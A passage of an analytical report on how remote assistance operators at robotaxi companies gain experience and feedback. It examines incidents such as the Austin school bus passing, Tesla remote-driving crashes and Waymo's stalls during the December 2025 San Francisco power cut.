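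A smaller team would give each member more experience with unusual situations. With only two members on duty, each would meet the rarest event more than twice a year. But two people could not have answered the calls from San Francisco in December 2025, and a company that plans for such an evening needs many more people who can handle difficult requests.

Specialisation also takes experience away from the other agents. In the example, the 60 agents outside the senior team handle no collisions (λ = 0). Some of them will eventually join that team having seen many blocked lanes but no crashes. Waymo gives new members special training, but working beside current members for a while would teach them things a course cannot, such as how a police officer at a crash scene talks to someone on a speaker.

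Concentrating rare cases among specialists works only if the difficult requests reach them. A collision automatically triggers an alert designed to reach operators in about a tenth of a second, but many other unusual situations begin as an ordinary question about a path. The agent who receives the question may be the least experienced on the shift and still has to realise, for example, that the cones ahead belong to a crime scene. A company that uses specialists therefore needs its ordinary agents to be good at the difficult task of recognising unusual cases.

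Pooling operators across cities widens the variety of situations each one sees. An agent working from a shared queue handles floods in one city and parades in another, but becomes less familiar with any particular street. At May Mobility, whose small team all works in one building, the number of miles driven limits operators' experience much more than how those miles are divided among them.

### What is left when the software improves

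The table is based on a constant rate of requests from a given event, but each software improvement removes some of those requests. At Motional, static obstacles fell from about 90 per cent of interactions in 2022 to 6 per cent in early 2026.

In an example with invented totals, a veteran who handled 2,000 interactions with the 2022 mix would have dealt with 1,800 static obstacles and 200 other situations. A recruit working with the 2026 mix would meet 200 other situations in only 213 interactions, matching the veteran within weeks on the experience that matters for today's work.

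The veteran's experience with 1,800 obstacles is still useful because it taught the operator how the tool works and how to judge a gap on a screen, and the obstacles the software still can't handle are probably the awkward ones. But a company that ranks its operators by total interventions or years in the job would overrate the veteran.

Motional published percentages but not totals, so it is unclear whether the other kinds of request became more common. If the number of other requests per mile stayed the same between 2022 and 2026, total requests per mile fell by about 89 per cent and requests about static obstacles almost disappeared. If the total per mile stayed the same, the other requests increased more than ninefold. Motional's account of steady improvement fits the first case better.

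Waymo's response to the San Francisco power cut will have a similar effect. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context, so they send agents fewer questions about dark traffic signals. The agents who practised answering those questions in December 2025 will seldom need the skill again, at least in that form.

Software tends to improve first on common problems, because they produce the most recordings to learn from and solving them brings the largest savings, so people handle rare problems for longer. If a company reduces its staff as the easy requests disappear, each remaining operator can meet more rare cases than before. The next table illustrates this with invented figures, assuming the software has learned to handle nine-tenths of the routine requests and none of the rare ones.

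| | Before | After, with fewer agents | After, with the same agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 100 | 11 | 100 |
| Routine requests a year | 990,000 | 99,000 | 99,000 |
| Rare requests a year | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| All requests per agent | 10,000 | about 9,900 | 1,090 |
| Rare requests per agent | 100 | about 910 | 100 |

A cut from 100 agents to 11 is unrealistic because rare requests take longer than routine ones. If a routine request takes ten seconds and a rare one five minutes, the total work falls by only about 70 per cent, and the company needs 31 agents. Each agent still handles about 320 rare requests a year, three times as many as before. A growing company could get the same result without dismissing anyone by expanding its fleet but not its number of agents.

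Keeping all 100 agents leaves each of them with the same 100 rare cases and long quiet stretches in between, even though it looks kinder and safer. Cutting staff has drawbacks too. Rare cases rise from one request in a hundred to about one in eleven, so recruits have fewer easy requests to learn on, and there are fewer people to call on in a blackout. The argument also fails if the software learns rare cases as quickly as common ones, since operators would then meet fewer of both.

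### Finding out whether the answer was right

According to Kahneman and Klein, people need prompt, clear feedback to learn good judgement, and remote operating jobs differ greatly in how much they provide. A remote driver who brakes too late sees the car roll over the stop line, but remote drivers cover little ground. At 23 km/h, about the speed Vay's drivers settled at, 2,000 hours of driving a year comes to 46,000 km, or 28,600 miles. At that rate, a driver would meet a once-per-million-miles event about once in 35 years. A Waymo agent meets such an event 24 times as often, but may never learn how it turned out.

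The agent does see some of what follows from the advice. If the car acts on it, the agent returns to the pool knowing at least that the software accepted it. When a request takes more than one step, the agent can also see the effects of the first answer. Waymo gave Markey an example in which a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, and the agent, who could now see what the first suggestion had left out, suggested rejoining the road.

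The software's acceptance of an answer is weak evidence that the answer was good, because the software cannot catch every mistake. A wrong answer about a police officer's gesture can look right for as long as the agent is watching. When the software resolves its own question before the agent replies, the agent doesn't find out whether their answer would have been right.

Zoox's operators may be better able to follow a car after advising it, because they also monitor the fleet. Tesla's operators connect to a car only when the company's software assigns them to it, so they probably cannot check on it later.

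The companies keep records that would fill this gap. Aurora starts recording as soon as a specialist opens the assistance tool. May Mobility records its agents' screens throughout their shifts and opens a ticket so that someone can review their actions. Tesla audits selected sessions every week. The recordings serve several purposes, though, and Aurora said its own were mainly for improving the product and its policies.

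Reviewing a random sample of requests works well for correcting habits. If reviewers check 5 per cent of an agent's 3,300 stops a year, the agent gets comments on about 165 of them, which is enough to correct a tendency to hurry or to misread lane markings. Random sampling is almost useless for rare events. At that rate, an agent who meets the once-per-million-miles event 0.68 times a year would have one such case reviewed every 29 years on average.

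Reviewers have to look for rare cases deliberately, much as May Mobility searches its database for poorly handled sessions. Several companies also review every crash. But an unusual case that ends well by luck causes no crash and may look fine in the database, so the agent concludes the answer was correct.

Agents can learn far more about rare cases from replayed events than from reviews. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo drives about 208 million miles a year, so an event that happens once per ten million miles occurs about 21 times a year across the company. One agent would meet it live about once in 15 years. If Waymo saved all 21 events and put them in the simulator, every agent could practise on them within a year. A recruit in the Philippines could practise on events that the senior team in the United States handled, even after the agents who handled them had left.

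Practice on replays differs from the job because trainees know that an exercise probably contains something unusual, while in live work an unusual case is one in thousands and comes without warning. Mixing unusual recordings into a long run of routine ones would be closer to the real task, although it would take more of the trainees' time. Outdated recordings also need to be removed, because a car with newer software may no longer send the same request to an operator.

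An easier remedy for ordinary live requests would be for the system to send the agent a clip of the ten seconds after the car moves on. None of the seven companies described doing this. An agent with 13 long stops in a shift would need about two minutes to watch every clip.

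## What do incidents show about operators' experience?

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo agent gave a car a wrong answer, and the car passed a stopped school bus, which is illegal in Texas. Outsiders know more about this error than about most because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is looking into it.

### The school bus in Austin

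Shortly before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars drove past the bus in the lane between it and the Waymo.

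After stopping, the Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, this time in the lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo and the car behind it drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

Four weeks after the NTSB published the agent's location, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey raised the possibility that the agent lacked a US licence or saw an outdated picture over a slow link. The location weakens both explanations. An agent in Michigan presumably had an American licence. The stop arms were out before the question and still out after the answer, so a brief delay in the picture would have made no difference.

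The preliminary findings do not cover the agent's training, time in the job or workload, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), therefore overstates the findings. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened, so it may not appear before 2027.

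Inexperience could explain the agent's wrong answer, although recognising a school bus's flashing lights and stop arm is among an agent's easier tasks. Long experience could also cause this error. If nearly all such questions concern buses with their signals off, an agent who has answered hundreds may expect the answer to be "No" and look less carefully.

The agent may also have had a poor view. The passing cars could have hidden the side of the bus, and glare may have obscured the camera image, since the Waymo was facing east under a clear sky about half an hour after sunrise. Traffic moving freely past the bus would also have suggested that its signals were off.

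The wording of the question is another possible explanation. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. A "No" could mean that the signals were off or that the agent could not see them. It is not public whether the agent could answer "I can't tell", which would have been the right answer if the picture was poor.

The agent's view and the wording of the question seem at least as likely as inexperience to explain the error, but nobody outside the investigation can rank these explanations or rule out a long queue of requests. Waymo logs its agents' interactions and is a party to the investigation, so the NTSB may be able to find out what was on the screen and how long the agent looked at it. Five human drivers also passed the bus, which makes the error look ordinary, though none of them had to answer a question about its signals.

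The NTSB is also investigating other cases in Austin, including one on 14 January and, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, one on 25 March. It would be wrong to count these as operators' mistakes without evidence that the cars sent requests for help. Agents in Novi also handle emergencies. The NTSB reported that after a Waymo hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a Novi agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. That agent's experience is also unknown.

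### Does the software catch bad advice?

All seven companies assured Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice. If the software always did, inexperienced operators would mostly cause delays, and high turnover would matter much less for safety.

Zoox made a stronger claim than Waymo. It wrote that its robotaxi "would not act upon" guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk, while Waymo wrote that its software "can also reject" suggestions. The Austin case is compatible with Waymo's statement, but it shows that a guarantee like Zoox's would be false for Waymo's cars.

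The argument is convincing for suggested paths, which a car can check against its own sensors, but much weaker for questions the software cannot answer by itself. The Waymo in Austin presumably sent its question about the signals because its software could not identify them with confidence.

The earlier example of an assistant who told a Waymo that a red light was green fits the same pattern. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* describes what appears to be the same event, in San Francisco in January 2024. The car stopped at a junction, then began to move while its light was red. A moped rider lost control, fell and slid in front of the car without touching it.

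How much operators' skill matters depends on how many of their wrong answers the software catches. If *w* is the share of operators' answers that are wrong, and *m* is the share of those wrong answers that the software misses, then the share of answers that lead to a wrong action is *w* × *m*. If both are 1%, one answer in 10,000 leads to a wrong action. But *m* will be higher for questions that the software could not settle by itself. If *m* is 90% for those questions and *w* is still 1%, about one answer in 110 leads to a wrong action.

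In both cases, halving the operators' errors halves the number of wrong actions. A good check makes each operator's mistake less dangerous, but skill still matters. Koopman considers deciding whether a car may pass a school bus to be part of driving, and calls the companies' claim that the computer is responsible for safety "really problematic".

The companies can fairly reply that one failure does not show how often the check works. Waymo's safety chief said that the company's cars handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week, according to Education Week (2026). At Waymo's California rate, its cars would make about 19,600 long stops in a week of 4 million miles. If each stop needed an answer and one answer in 200 were wrong, there would be 98 wrong answers a week. About one of these would get through each week if the software caught 99 per cent of them, and about ten if it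 caught 90 per cent. One publicised error in Austin is compatible with either rate.

The small number of known failures is not evidence that the check works well, either. The Austin bus carried cameras that film passing vehicles, and the school district reports violations. A wrong answer at an ordinary junction usually does not become public unless there is a crash.

Waymo could safely measure how often its software accepts wrong answers. It already replays real events in a simulator, so it could give the software deliberately wrong answers there and count how many it accepts, separately for paths, traffic lights and school buses. Markey's report contains no such figures for any company.

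### Tesla's crashes under remote control

Tesla's remote operators can steer as well as advise. Federal filings describe three crashes that happened while operators were steering, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026).

| Date and place | Why the operator took over | Speed | What the car hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car would not move forward | 8 mph | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb |
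| January 2026, Austin | The safety monitor asked for help with navigation | 9 mph | A temporary construction barricade |
| May 2026, Houston | The car had stopped on a dead-end street | 2 mph | A tree stump on a grassy slope |

Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* also reported that both Austin cars had a safety monitor on board and no passengers. The monitor in the July crash had minor injuries, according to *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*. All three crashes happened below Tesla's 10 mph limit for remote driving, and the low speeds probably kept the damage small.

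Crash reports cover only collisions, so Electrek's remark that every remote intervention in them ended in a collision does not show how often interventions lead to crashes. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take over, so the three crashes could be out of 50 interventions or 5,000.

Inexperience is a more plausible explanation for the July crash than for any other case here. The operator accelerated, turned left and drove up the kerb. Vay's trainees also tended to leave their lane in slow turns, but did so about one-twelfth as often once they had 200 km of practice. Tesla's driverless service had started only in June, so the operator had less than two months' experience in it, but may have had more from earlier test driving.

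Operators may not get enough steering practice on the job, however long they stay. Tesla allows remote driving only as a last resort. If a typical takeover covers 50 metres, an operator would need 4,000 of them to reach 200 km. Tesla's operators therefore need to get most of their steering practice in training.

The other two crashes may have had different causes. The barricade scraped the car's front left corner, so the operator, watching a flat screen, may have misjudged the car's width or its distance from the barricade. Guide lines like those on Vay's screens might have helped. Tesla described the stump in Houston as hidden, and more practice would not have helped the operator see it through the grass. An experienced driver might still have kept off the slope, unless the street was too narrow to turn in.

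### The power cut in San Francisco

The known problem with remote assistance during the power cut of 20 December 2025 was that answers came late. The times below come from Waymo and from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Traffic lights start to go dark, but Waymo's cars cross the junctions without notable trouble |
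| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation where the power cut began and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests to agents rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo about a car blocking an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
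| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher is still on hold about a Waymo blocking a street near a fire |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives most of its reports about Waymo's cars |

Some accounts overstate how many cars stalled. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis did, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) gives a similar figure. Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops, about two for each car in the area. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo first withheld such figures as trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), and disclosed them three weeks later.

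Waymo acknowledged in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that the backlog of requests made congestion worse in some cases. It also reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which allows a rough test of whether it simply had too few agents.

If half of those crossings happened in the worst hour and each needed one answer, the 3,500 answers would take about ten hours of work at ten seconds each, or 58 hours at one minute each. If about 70 agents were on duty, as in February, they could do 70 hours of work in that hour, but they also had to answer requests from every other city. A shortage of agents can therefore explain the backlog only if answers took about a minute or more, if cars sent repeated requests, or if only some agents were certified to answer them. All three are plausible. In gridlock, for example, an agent may have to wait for a gap before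 confirming that a car can go.

Poor connections may also have played a part. The power cut knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car without a signal cannot reach an agent, however many are free. Guillaud (2026), in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis*, summarises an interview with a Waymo depot worker who remembered a fire where remote staff struggled to connect to a car that was in the way. The worker also believed that staff in the Philippines can take control of cars, which Waymo denies, so the interview is weak evidence about how remote assistance works.

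Cars also blocked one another. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, wrote on the Stanford CIS website that someone may have to free some robotaxis before others, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately. An agent who takes one request at a time from a shared queue might give the right answer for a car that still can't move because another Waymo is blocking its exit. Solving this would take someone who can see the whole street.

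Workload best explains the delays, and it came more from Waymo's rules than from its agents. The company had introduced the confirmation requests early on, when its fleet was small. It kept carrying passengers for almost six hours after the first lights went dark. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure". More experienced agents would probably have answered faster, but fewer requests or an earlier suspension would have helped much more. Waymo has since added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals spike.

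Cars with a human driver on board avoid the queue. Tesla (2026) told California's regulator that its cars in the state, which carry human drivers, completed all their rides that day.

Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was a second bottleneck. City dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Dispatchers had had similar trouble on 8 June 2025, when they made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response.

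At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and described more training for its hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It would not tell city supervisors its ratio of remote operators to cars or when it would have more capacity. Training might shorten each call, but callers on hold would still have to wait for someone to become free.

The city could not clearly separate the effects of Waymo's cars from those of the power cut. It identified 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but thought that busy staff had left many others unrecorded. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, concluded that regulators need to control how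 companies use remote assistance. Requiring the company to show that it can respond to several hundred cars at once might have helped the ambulance, but a rule about operators' licences or location would not have.

### Independence Day 2026

The traffic jam in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 looked similar from the street, but there is much less evidence that remote operators caused it. More than 100,000 people went to the waterfront for fireworks, and Waymo's cars blocked junctions in the crowds. KQED reported that more than 30 of them got stuck in the event's only parking area, and The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reported that dozens stalled.

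Several cars ran out of battery in the traffic. Tow trucks could not reach them, and clearing the cars took two hours, according to The Star. Waymo told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed to the jam and that its roadside team had worked quickly. According to these accounts, the delay came from dead batteries and blocked tow trucks, which a remote agent cannot fix.

The company had prepared for the evening. It sent an employee to the city's emergency centre, agreed to limit where people could hail its cars, and had a team that could take manual control of stuck vehicles. If any skill was missing, it was foreseeing that cars would drain their batteries in a jam and withdrawing them while the roads were still open. A fleet manager makes that decision, and experience of earlier public events would help.

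Politicians have focused on communication. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* reported that Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman, proposed a bill that would require companies to run a 24-hour hotline for public officials and provide emergency response plans. The bill would address the December failure better than the July one, when Waymo already had someone in the room with the city's emergency staff.

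### When the car does not ask

An operator's skill also makes no difference if a car in trouble never requests help, which Koopman considers a common failure. In May 2026, according to The Star, a Waymo carrying Elliot Slade and his fiancée drove into a closed freeway lane south of San Francisco. It swerved through cones, sped up, and passed a truck and road workers while police officers shouted at it to stop. Slade pressed the support button, but nobody answered until the car had left the freeway.

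Slade was calling rider support, a separate service from the agents who advise the cars. There is no public record of whether the car sent those agents a request, or whether they could see the car or could have stopped it. If it sent no request, even an experienced agent could not have helped.

Waymo recalled the software in June. Besides correcting it, the company made changes that "enable more Remote Assistance capability" when a car enters a freeway construction zone, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). This gives agents a larger role in a dangerous situation that few of them have probably handled often. They will have to interpret cones, trucks and people on foot, perhaps within seconds, and they can practise for it only if Waymo adds recordings of cases like Slade's to its simulator.
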